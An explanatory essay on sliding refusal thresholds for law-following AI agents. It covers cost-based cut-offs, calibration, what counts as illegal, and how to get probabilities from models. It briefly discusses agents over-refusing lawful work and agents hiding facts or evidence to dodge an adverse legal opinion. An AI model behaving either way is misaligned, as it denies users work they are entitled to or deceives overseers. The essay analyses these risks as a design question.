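# Can language models estimate the probability that an act is illegal well enough for sliding refusal thresholds?

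## The sliding threshold and the probability it needs

Law-following AI is a proposal that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf, should refuse to break the law even when instructed to. But neither people nor machines can always tell in advance whether an act is illegal. One answer is a sliding threshold, under which the agent declines an act once its probability of illegality (the estimated chance that the act, on the facts known, breaks an applicable law) reaches a cut-off. The cut-off is lower when the possible harm is more serious. The probabilities would come from a language model, so the rule's reliability depends on how accurately the model estimates them.

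Suppose a business owner tells an agent to delete every e-mail older than three years. This is normally lawful, but it is illegal if some rule obliges the business to keep the messages, for instance because they are evidence in an upcoming lawsuit. Say the agent estimates a 2% probability that the deletion is illegal. If the owner runs a café and the mailbox holds newsletters and delivery times, most people would accept that risk. If the owner makes heart valves and the mailbox holds the only copies of patients' complaints about a defect, deleting them at the same 2% risk looks reckless. The law and the probability are the same in both cases, but a wrongful deletion would do much more harm in the second.

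### From costs to a cut-off

Let *p* be the probability of illegality, *L* the cost of performing the act if it is illegal, and *C* the cost of declining it if it is lawful. Performing the act has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Declining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The agent should decline when the first figure is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

*p* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *L*).

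Only the ratio of the two costs matters, not the units.

| Cost of an illegal act relative to a needless refusal (*L*/*C*) | Cut-off | The deletion request, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | delete |
| 9 | 10% | delete |
| 99 | 1% | decline |
| 999 | 0.1% | decline |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | decline |

The café might belong in the second row and the valve maker in the fourth. Once the ratio is large, multiplying it by ten divides the cut-off by about ten.

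This is the standard rule for any yes-or-no classification, in law or elsewhere, in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives it in the same way and credits it to Elkan. It adds that each record can have its own threshold when the severity of mistakes varies between records, which is effectively a sliding threshold.

For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the agent has only two options and that *C* is known. A real agent could also ask a lawyer or request more facts. A more serious setting can raise both *L* and *C*, and if both grow a hundredfold, the cut-off does not move. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of an autonomous weapon: permissive targeting kills civilians, but wrongly refusing a lawful target endangers the soldiers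 relying on the weapon.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea behind this rule, though not the formula, comes from writing on law-following AI. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe (2022) considered a system that simply minimizes illegality and rejected it as too risk-averse to be useful. In the terms above, such a system sets *C* to zero, so its cut-off is also zero and it would refuse everyone, including the café owner. O'Keefe suggested weighting legal downsides heavily instead, to keep legal risk at an acceptable level.

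The post sketches the procedure in pseudocode. If an act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it. If the act may be illegal, the agent passes all the relevant information to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer but would probably be at least partly automated in the long run. The Counselor returns the probability and the expected legal downsides of an idealized dispute in which everyone knew the facts. The agent then decides whether to act by weighing these against the benefit to the person it works for. If the act is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent does it.

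The weighing step is equivalent to the earlier formula. If the benefit is *B*, the legal downside is *D*, and the benefit arrives whether or not the act is legal, then acting is worthwhile as long as *p* × *D* is smaller than *B*. The cut-off is therefore *B*/*D*, which is the earlier expression with *C* = *B* and *L* = *D* − *B*. The sketch still differs from a pure sliding threshold because it rules out clearly illegal acts, however large the benefit.

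O'Keefe also saw that the Counselor's estimate is vulnerable because it depends on what the agent tells it, and an agent trying to avoid a negative opinion may leave out awkward facts. Even an excellent legal forecaster will then produce bad probabilities. In a reply to a reader, O'Keefe added that substantial uncertainty might be decisive against an act if nobody has yet deliberated about a comparable one. The formula can account for this only through *p*, so a novel act is riskier if its novelty makes illegality more likely, not merely because the probability is hard to estimate.

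Three years later, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed the proposal at length in *Law-Following AI* but stayed cautious on this point. They are open to letting such agents run "some amount of legal risk". An earlier version, posted as *Law-Following AI* (2025), said more firmly that agents should be allowed to do so. The research agenda in both versions includes two questions that anyone designing a sliding threshold would have to answer. The first is how an agent should decide that an act is likely to violate the law, whether by its own legal reasoning, by predicting a court's decision, or in some other way. The second is how rigorously it should obey, that is, when it may do something that it predicts may be unlawful. They answer the second question with "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws.

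The workshop held in August 2025 left both questions open. Its proceedings describe an agent that must judge whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law", and leave the meaning of "undue" to future work. The cut-off *C*/(*C* + *L*) is the simplest way to define "undue" precisely. The proceedings also repeat the practical point that agents would be far less efficient if they had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question, which is a reason to have a machine make the estimate.

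In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith recommend imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and choosing the response that works best as a policy for all of them. They write that some tasks might be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other users is large.

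These figures are rates of misuse, not probabilities of illegality. The two differ because a harmful use can be legal and an illegal act can harm no one. The constitution therefore does not require Claude to decline acts that have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being illegal, but the same kind of reasoning applies to them. Under the formula, declining at a misuse rate of 1 in 1,000 makes sense if one harmful use is at least 999 times as bad as one needless refusal. At a rate of 1 in 1 million, it has to be at least 999,999 times as bad.

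Askell and Carlsmith also insist that *C* is real, and that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The constitution's counterpart to O'Keefe's "clearly illegal" branch is a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping with mass-casualty weapons. These apply where Claude would knowingly cross the line or thinks it quite likely that it would. In less certain cases, Claude goes back to weighing, even though these cases involve some of the gravest harms on the list.

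### What makes a probability good

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the acts given a 10% probability of being illegal, about one in ten should prove illegal. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of rain. It should rain on about 80% of the days that receive an 80% forecast, so only a long run of days can test the forecast. Similarly, a 2% forecast that an act is illegal is not wrong just because the act turns out to be illegal.

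Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to give higher probabilities to illegal acts than to lawful ones. A common measure is the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as the share of all possible pairs, each with one case that had the outcome and one that didn't, in which the case with the outcome received the higher probability. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

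In this example, a model sorts ten acts, five of them illegal, into two equal groups. One act is illegal in the group it rates safer, and four are in the riskier group. The table shows how the usual scores change when only the stated probabilities change and the groups stay the same, except in the last row, which drops the sorting.

| Estimates | Safer group (1 of 5 illegal) | Riskier group (4 of 5 illegal) | ECE | Brier score | C-statistic |
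|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 5% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.80 |
| Underconfident | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Too low throughout | 5% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.80 |
| Same number for every act | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across groups, weighted by the size of each group. In the overconfident row both gaps are 15 points, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for illegal and 0 for lawful; lower is better. In the calibrated row the estimate is off by 0.2 for eight acts and by 0.8 for two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Some papers use Brier's original definition, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes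 and so doubles the score. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

The last row shows that a model can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell one act from another, if it gives every act the overall rate of illegality. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore advise reporting ECE together with a measure such as the Brier score, which splits into a loss from poor calibration and a loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. The Brier score can also look good for such a model when illegality is rare. If one act in a hundred is illegal, a model that always answers 1% scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0.

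The ECE in the table compares the probability of illegality with how often acts were illegal. Another version compares a model's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict was right. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the two can differ even when there are only two possible answers, and the difference is serious for a refusal rule. For example, a model might give five new acts a 10% probability of illegality when one of them is illegal, and give five others 90% when all five are illegal. It then has 90% confidence in each of its ten verdicts, and nine are right, so the ECE for its verdicts is zero even though its probability of illegality is ten points too low for both groups.

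Discrimination alone could be enough for a fixed threshold, which uses the same cut-off however grave the act. In the first four rows of the table the ranking never changes, so a builder can try different cut-offs on past cases with known answers and keep the one whose errors do the least harm, whether or not the stated probabilities are accurate. But a cut-off found that way suits only one ratio between the harm of wrongly helping and the harm of wrongly refusing. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the search has to start again whenever this ratio changes, whereas calibrating the probabilities once serves every ratio. Under a sliding threshold the ratio can change with every request. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise describes cost-based methods as heavily dependent on accurate probability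 estimates.

### Overconfidence and one-sided bias

The overconfident row and the row that is too low throughout have the same ECE, Brier score and C-statistic, but they represent different faults. Overconfident estimates lie too close to 0 or 1, so they understate the probability of illegality when the model leans towards "lawful" (5% where the truth is 20%) and overstate it when the model leans towards "illegal" (95% where the truth is 80%). Underconfident estimates lie too close to the middle. With one-sided bias, the estimates of illegality are all too low or all too high, whichever way the model leans.

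Medical statisticians separate these faults by fitting a line. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual form:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × log-odds of the stated probability,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Perfect calibration has α = 0 and β = 1. A slope β below 1 is the usual sign of overconfidence. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, acts given 1% prove illegal about 9% of the time, and acts given 99% about 91% of the time. The intercept α captures one-sided bias. If β is 1 and the true odds are three times the stated odds, 1% should have been 3%, and 50% should have been 75%.

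Most requests to an agent are presumably lawful, so most of its estimates of the probability of illegality will be near zero. In that range, overconfidence is hard to distinguish from a bias towards "lawful", because both make the estimates too low. Distinguishing them requires test cases that the model rates as probably illegal, and a sample of ordinary requests may contain very few.

The sign of α is also easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a model with β = 0.56 and α = −1.83, and interprets this as overconfidence combined with risk estimates that are too low on average. In the equation above, a negative α indicates estimates that are too high. The study's ECE supports that reading. About 14.7% of the women had the condition. If the average prediction had been lower than that, the ECE could not have exceeded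 the sum of the two percentages, or about 29 points, but the reported ECE is 34. *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases*, a systematic review, also reverses the meaning of the sign. Comparing the average stated probability with the share of acts that proved illegal is a simpler check that avoids this problem. The slope in the diabetes study is even less reliable. The test set had 160 women and 23 cases, and the confidence interval for β runs from 0.11 to 1.09, which includes a model with no overconfidence.

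## Defining what the model is asked to predict

Checking calibration requires outcomes, such as whether it rained on the day a forecast covered. An agent that deletes old e-mails usually never learns whether the deletion was legal, because hardly anyone takes a deletion to court. Whoever builds or audits a sliding threshold therefore has to decide what it would mean for an act to "prove illegal". The main candidates are the ruling an actual court would give, the ruling an idealized, fully informed tribunal would give, and the best reading of the law. The probability that the same act is illegal can be very different under each definition.

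### Three meanings of "illegal"

Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do, as Lera, Firouzi and colleagues recall in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026). In their article on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues see the appeal of having an agent follow such predictions, because this ties the agent to an existing human authority and because courts settle questions that legal texts leave open. The approach also suits auditors, since anyone can compare the forecasts with a large number of rulings.

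Court outcomes often don't show whether conduct was legal. Of the 102,721 US civil cases that Lera and colleagues sampled, 34% ended in a settlement, which leaves the question undecided. Another 44% ended in a loss for the plaintiff, but that group includes dismissals on procedural grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

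Under a literal forecast, the agent could also lower the chance of an adverse ruling by hiding evidence, intimidating a juror or persuading the President to grant a pardon, though none of this would make the act lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude such considerations, comparing the problem to the "Erie guess" in American law. A federal court applying state law sometimes has to guess how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be improper to base that guess on the swing judge being easy to bribe.

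The valve maker's mailbox shows how large the gap can be. If the agent deletes the only copies of the complaints, the patients may never learn the complaints existed. The chance that a court will ever condemn the deletion could be one in a thousand, even if every court that knew the facts would condemn it. Asking "if this came to court, would the court find a violation?" removes the chance of never being caught from the estimate, but the answer still depends on whether evidence was lost and whether one side has better lawyers.

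O'Keefe's 2022 post removes these as well. In its idealized dispute, everyone knows the facts, both sides have equal legal resources, and side issues such as jurisdiction or the legal status of an AI system are set aside. This suits a refusal rule, because the harm to the patients is the same whether or not anyone finds out about the deletion. But no such tribunal exists, so an auditor has to build a substitute, such as the specially created arbitration panel the post mentions, and would probably get far fewer verdicts from it than the courts supply.

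The idealized standard also counts violations that nobody currently pursues. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. They add that automated monitoring of data protection rules could give rarely enforced rules more force than legislators intended.

If illegality is defined by the best reading of the law, the agent studies the statutes and cases and reaches its own conclusion. This definition doesn't depend on a tribunal, so it works even for rules that no court will ever apply. The law-following AI article objects that an agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. Outsiders would also struggle to tell an honest interpretation from a rationalization. Participants at the workshop asked whether an agent should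 be a textualist, who follows the wording of a law, or a purposivist, who follows its aims. Anyone who writes an answer key for a calibration test has to make the same choice, so a model's score partly measures its agreement with whoever wrote the key.

For a refusal rule, the idealized tribunal's ruling seems the best target. Actual rulings are the most plentiful substitute, and lawyers' answer keys can fill in where there are no rulings. Even a perfect forecast would leave out the explanation, so a business owner who receives only "2%" would have no reasoning to dispute. The proceedings call judgment prediction crucial but "not the whole picture", because legal systems also depend on explanations.

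### Facts, law and adjudicator

The probability of illegality combines uncertainty about what the facts are, what the law means, and how the person deciding would apply it. Written out, it is

P(illegal) = Σ P(facts) × P(reading of the law | facts) × P(finding of illegality | facts, reading),

where the sum runs over every combination of possible facts and possible readings.

Suppose that, in the deletion request from the previous section, there is a 2% chance that a lawsuit is coming. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the duty to keep evidence covers these messages (the broad reading) and a 20% chance that it doesn't (the narrow reading). A tribunal would find a violation 90% of the time under the broad reading and 15% of the time under the narrow one, where some other duty might still apply. If a lawsuit is coming, the probability that the deletion is illegal is therefore 0.8 × 0.9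 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%. If no lawsuit is coming, suppose that an obscure record-keeping rule leaves a 0.5% chance that it is illegal.

| State of the facts | Chance of this state | Chance of illegality in this state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit is coming | 2% | 75% | 1.50% |
| No lawsuit is coming | 98% | 0.5% | 0.49% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.99% |

The total is 2%, as in the original example. Legal research would barely change it. Even if the agent became certain that the broad reading is correct, the total would rise only to about 2.3%. Asking the owner whether anyone has threatened to sue would change it much more. If the answer is reliable, a "yes" would raise the total to 75% and a "no" would lower it to 0.5%. With a cut-off of 1%, the agent declines at first but can go ahead after a "no". With a cut-off of 10%, it deletes without asking, although a "yes" would have stopped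 it.

The terms in the sum depend on which outcome the model predicts. If the outcome is the best reading of the law, the sum needs no term for the adjudicator. Forecasting what a court will actually do requires further terms for whether anyone sues and what they can prove.

One way to estimate uncertainty about the law is to collect several defensible interpretations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a set of "reasonable interpreters", who must rely on the text of the rules, have legal or practical support for their method, and reason without contradiction. Each decides whether an agent's actions comply. The entropy of their verdicts approximates how ambiguous the rules are in that situation. It is zero if all the interpreters agree and highest if they split evenly. Narrowing the permitted methods of interpretation, as legal canons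 do for judges, can reduce disagreement. An 80–20 split among interpreters does not mean there is an 80% chance that a court would rule with the majority, since judges may favour one method over another.

The adjudicator seems to matter more in some areas of law than in others. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano chose this area because French law lists factors for judges to consider without saying how to weigh them. Models trained on a single judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, on a measure that balances false alarms against misses. What the single-judge models learned did not transfer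 to other judges. Some of their advantage may come from local differences in the families who come to court.

Lera and colleagues used a much broader sample and found that information about judges and law firms added little once their model had the court record and the results of similar cases. Where the adjudicator does matter, an idealized tribunal could average over many judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for real disputes about the law governing AI agents, which a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country would hear first.

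### When the decisive fact is missing

An agent can get the law right and still produce a bad probability if it assumes a missing fact without saying so. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a closely related fault. The researchers worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them access to its staff training materials. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and left one to four decisive facts out of 56% of them, so that the right answer to those was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance.

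| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, stricter prompt | Incomplete cases, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the four systems answered an average of only 15% of the incomplete questions correctly. Cases with one missing fact were generally harder to recognize than cases with several. GPT 5.2 was right on 70% of the questions missing four facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM were right on 7% of those missing one.

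The standard prompt probably made these results worse, because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case could be inconclusive. The stricter prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the facts they needed. All three models that received it improved on the incomplete cases, but GPT 5.2 then also answered "inconclusive" on many cases that it could have decided.

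Afane and colleagues got better results by dividing the work among three copies of a model. In their procedure, SPEC, the first copy lists everything the law requires, the second checks each item against the stated facts, and the third reviews the result. SPEC gives a verdict only once the review finds no critical gap. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the checking and the review into one step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

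The benefits study tested verdicts, whereas a sliding threshold uses probabilities. A model can state a probability even when a fact is missing, but the probability has to account for that gap. If the agent in the deletion example assumes that no lawsuit is coming, it will report 0.5% instead of 2%, and a 1% cut-off will let the deletion through. The study doesn't show how often models make this mistake when asked for a number, or in which direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact, and the balance between wrongful denials and approvals differed between models.

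The researchers also created their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. Real files are messier, with conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. For example, an owner who says "nobody is suing us" may have forgotten an angry letter.

### Why decided cases are a skewed test

Past rulings are the obvious test set, but the disputes that reach a ruling are not typical. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why with a model that Klerman and Lee restate in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Each dispute is a point on a line. The defendant loses if the point lies beyond the legal standard and wins otherwise. Both sides know the standard but misjudge the position of their own case a little. They go to trial if

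*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*,

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *C* is the two sides' total cost of a trial, *S* is their total cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake.

If $1 million is at stake and a trial costs $100,000 more than a settlement, the parties go to trial only when their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 10 percentage points. If the plaintiff believes that the case lies exactly on the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, their estimates are 50% and 16%, and they go to trial. If both place it two standard deviations further down, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. They disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but that disagreement leads to a trial only when the case is close to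 the legal standard.

The model's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs win about half of all trials, has held up poorly. Its more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has much better support. Klerman and Lee describe a study of medical malpractice claims in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried cases. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of claims without one. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. A study of New York cases found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

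The skew changes direction, which makes testing a model harder. The malpractice trials contained too few violations and the medieval trials too many, so no standard correction will work for every area of law.

Court records do include some clear cases. Lera and colleagues found that the most predictable cases settled less often than moderately uncertain ones. They suggest that defendants facing near-certain defeat may default and that courts may dismiss weak claims early. The cases that stayed in court longest were hard to predict from the start. A test built from full court records will therefore include more easy cases than one built from contested judgments. Neither test will include the café's newsletters, because nobody would sue over them.

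The way cases reach court can damage calibration because people sue partly over things they know and the model doesn't. If the path to court depended only on things the model can also see, acts given a 10% probability would be illegal 10% of the time both inside and outside court. The remaining problem would be that litigated cases offer few tests of the very low probabilities that most everyday requests deserve. To see how large the damage could be, suppose that half of all litigated acts are illegal but only one everyday act in a hundred is, and that illegal acts look the same to the model in both groups, as do lawful ones. A model with perfect calibration on the litigated cases would then overstate the odds of illegality 99-fold on everyday requests. It would give 50% where the right probability is 1%, and 90% where it is about 8%, so the café owner would face constant needless refusals.

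Tests that use judges' written opinions have another weakness. Lera and colleagues note that many prediction studies describe each case using the facts as the court found them, which nobody had before the decision. Using those facts removes the first term of the sum. A model could be well calibrated on such summaries and still do badly on the one-line instruction to delete everything older than three years. Opinions also often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning behind the decision, according to scholarship that O'Keefe and colleagues cite in the workshop proceedings.

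The proceedings advise checking whether a benchmark's inputs represent real-world cases. For a refusal rule, that means sampling requests that agents actually receive, establishing the facts behind each one, and giving the complete files to a panel of lawyers. This is slow, but the panel's answers come closer to those of the idealized tribunal than past judgments do.

### Questions the law does not answer

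Some legal questions may have no right answer for a panel to find. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* that an AI system should say so when that is the case. They distinguish indeterminacy in the law itself, which more information could not resolve, from gaps in the model's knowledge. Their example involves three overlapping treaties on marine biodiversity. Researchers collect genetic material from a country's coastal waters and the neighbouring high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge, and a company later develops a product from the data.

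The duty to give notice before collecting is clear, so the system should state it. Whether the community must receive a share of the benefits is contested. One treaty requires sharing but does not extend to the high seas, while another covers the high seas but does not settle how it relates to the first. On this question, Nanda and colleagues want the system to set out the competing obligations without choosing between them, and to warn that it may have missed relevant provisions. In an earlier test with 15 questions about these treaties, the best model found only 53% of the provisions that applied.

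If "illegal" means illegal on the best reading of the law, no outcome will ever settle whether a contested act was illegal, so a model's 50% estimate for that act cannot count for or against its calibration. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may meet law that is "genuinely indeterminate", which is one of their reasons for considering predictions of court decisions instead.

A court that takes such a case has to decide it, and a model can forecast the decision. Calibration does not require the law to have determined the answer in advance. If judges split evenly on a certain kind of question, a model that always assigns 50% is perfectly calibrated, though its estimates do not discriminate between the two outcomes.

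Results from civil litigation are consistent with this. Lera and colleagues had their model predict, at each stage of a case, whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one forecast in twenty was that confident. For the hardest cases, adding details about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers did not improve accuracy. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law left those cases open or the parties knew things missing from the record.

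The confident forecasts succeed mostly on easy cases, so their success is not evidence that models can predict how courts will resolve indeterminate questions. On some questions, including some about the rules that bind governments, no court will ever rule. A model can then forecast only the verdict of an imagined tribunal, whose members might well disagree.

Nanda and colleagues also object that people should be the ones to choose between defensible readings, and that a single answer hides the choice, especially from those who cannot afford a lawyer to challenge it. Better forecasting would not answer this objection, but an agent can meet part of it by explaining the reason for its probability. The threshold rule treats a 50% probability the same whether a fact is missing or the law is contested, but the agent should ask the owner in the first case and, in the second, consult a lawyer or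 get a decision from someone with the authority to take the legal risk.

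## Getting a probability from a model

The usual ways to get a probability from a model are to ask for one, to read the probabilities the model computes for words such as "yes" and "no", to collect many answers and count them, or to use a model that returns probabilities instead of text. These methods can disagree about the same act. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so builders have to measure calibration themselves.

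### Four methods

The simplest method is to ask the model, "From 0 to 100%, how likely is it that deleting these e-mails is illegal?" The figure it writes in reply is called a verbalized confidence, and getting one requires only sending text and reading the answer. Models, like people, tend to write probabilities in round numbers. In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Rounding does little harm at a cut-off of 50%, but at a cut-off of 1% the nearest round figures are 0 and 5%, so the decision depends on which way the model rounded.

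The second method reads token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends with "Is this act illegal? Answer:", the builder can look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Some probability goes to other words, so the usual step is to divide by the total:

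P(illegal) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If "Yes" has a probability of 6% and "No" has 69%, the estimate is 6/(6 + 69), or 8%. In a variant called P(True), the builder shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "true". Both methods need token probabilities, which developers often withhold. Michael and colleagues could not get usable ones from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3.

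Token probabilities also mislead when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written "so the deletion is lawful", the word "No" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning before it included doubts. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can also make token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after this training. Accuracy rose, but the ECE of the token probabilities also rose, by almost 16 points on average and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

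Sampling means asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its replies, and counting how often it answers "illegal". If 3 of 40 answers are "illegal", the estimate is 7.5%. This works with any model but multiplies the computation needed, and it measures how consistently the model reaches a verdict, not how often the verdict is right. A model that has learned a statute wrongly may repeat the same mistake 40 times. With 40 answers, the smallest estimate above zero is 2.5%, and applying a cut-off of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 answers.

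Some models' output hardly varies. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that GPT-5.2's output concentrated on a single option when it should have been spread over several, and that GPT-4.1 mini always picked the first option. This makes both sampling and reading token probabilities less reliable, because both depend on the spread of the model's output.

The newest method is to use a decision model, which *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes as a language model that takes a text and a closed question and returns a probability for each listed option. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and a community index now lists more than 170. Most builders would use them through a paid interface, though some models can run on a builder's own computers. Two of the four that Demir tested cost 2 and 6 cents per 1,000 questions.

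The meaning of the probability depends on how the developer made the model. Jev's developer trains it so that its probabilities match outcomes. Some open alternatives read an ordinary model's token probabilities over the option letters, so they may share the weaknesses of that method. According to the evaluations Demir reviews, decision models do best when the supplied text contains the answer. They often overstate the probability of the most likely option, and their calibration changes with the wording of the question. Jev's confidence can also stay high when the prompt contains nothing relevant to the answer. That would be a serious fault in the deletion example, where the agent doesn't know whether a lawsuit is coming. The next section covers decision models' results on legal questions, along with the other legal tests.

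### From a verdict to a probability of illegality

Many systems return a verdict and a confidence *c* that the verdict is right. If "illegal" and "lawful" are the only two possibilities, the probability that the act is illegal is *c* when the verdict is "illegal" and 1 − *c* when it is "lawful". For example, a verdict of "lawful" with 91% confidence implies a 9% probability that the act is illegal.

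The conversion makes small differences in confidence important. Confidence of 91% that an act is legal converts to a 9% probability that it is illegal, and confidence of 99% converts to 1%. With a cut-off of 5%, the agent would decline in the first case and act in the second, even though both confidence levels may sound like "very sure". As the first section showed, well-calibrated verdicts don't guarantee well-calibrated converted probabilities, so an auditor has to test the converted probabilities separately.

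Confidence in a multiple-choice answer does not convert in this way. Suppose a model chooses between four accounts of the deletion request:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Lawful, because no duty to keep the messages applies | 60% |
| B. Lawful, because other copies exist | 25% |
| C. Illegal, because the messages are evidence | 10% |
| D. Illegal, because of a record-keeping rule | 5% |

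The probability of illegality is 15%, the sum of C and D. If the model gives only its 60% probability for A, the other 40% could belong entirely to B or entirely to C and D, so the probability of illegality could be anything from 0 to 40%. Many legal test questions don't ask about illegality at all. For example, a question may ask which of five sentences summarizes a court's ruling, and a model's 70% confidence in its answer is not a probability that someone broke the law.

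Asking for a probability for every option helps only if the probabilities are coherent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four mutually exclusive answers in turn. The four confidences should have added up to 100%, but when the answer appeared as the model's own, their total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Dividing each confidence by the total makes them add up to 100% but doesn't show which of them was wrong.

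A mistake in the conversion can also distort a published result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. Nel asked each model for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but stated a probability below 50% only once, so it was evidently reporting its confidence in its own answer. Nel scored the figures as probabilities of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a large error, and GPT-5.2 received an ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five. Its average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy 65.3%, so it was overconfident, but only by about 15 points. Three of the other models show the same mismatch to a smaller degree, while Claude Opus 4.5 mostly reported the probability of "yes", as instructed.

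In a refusal rule, this confusion would turn "lawful, 95% sure" into a 95% probability of illegality, so the agent would refuse the requests it was most sure were lawful.

### Confidence on hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of stated confidence, which they preregistered. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept the roughly 6,300 questions to which every model gave a usable answer. On average, the models were 88% confident and answered 79% of the questions correctly.

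The average obscures the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists also find in people. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on easy science trivia and reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence changing less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier.

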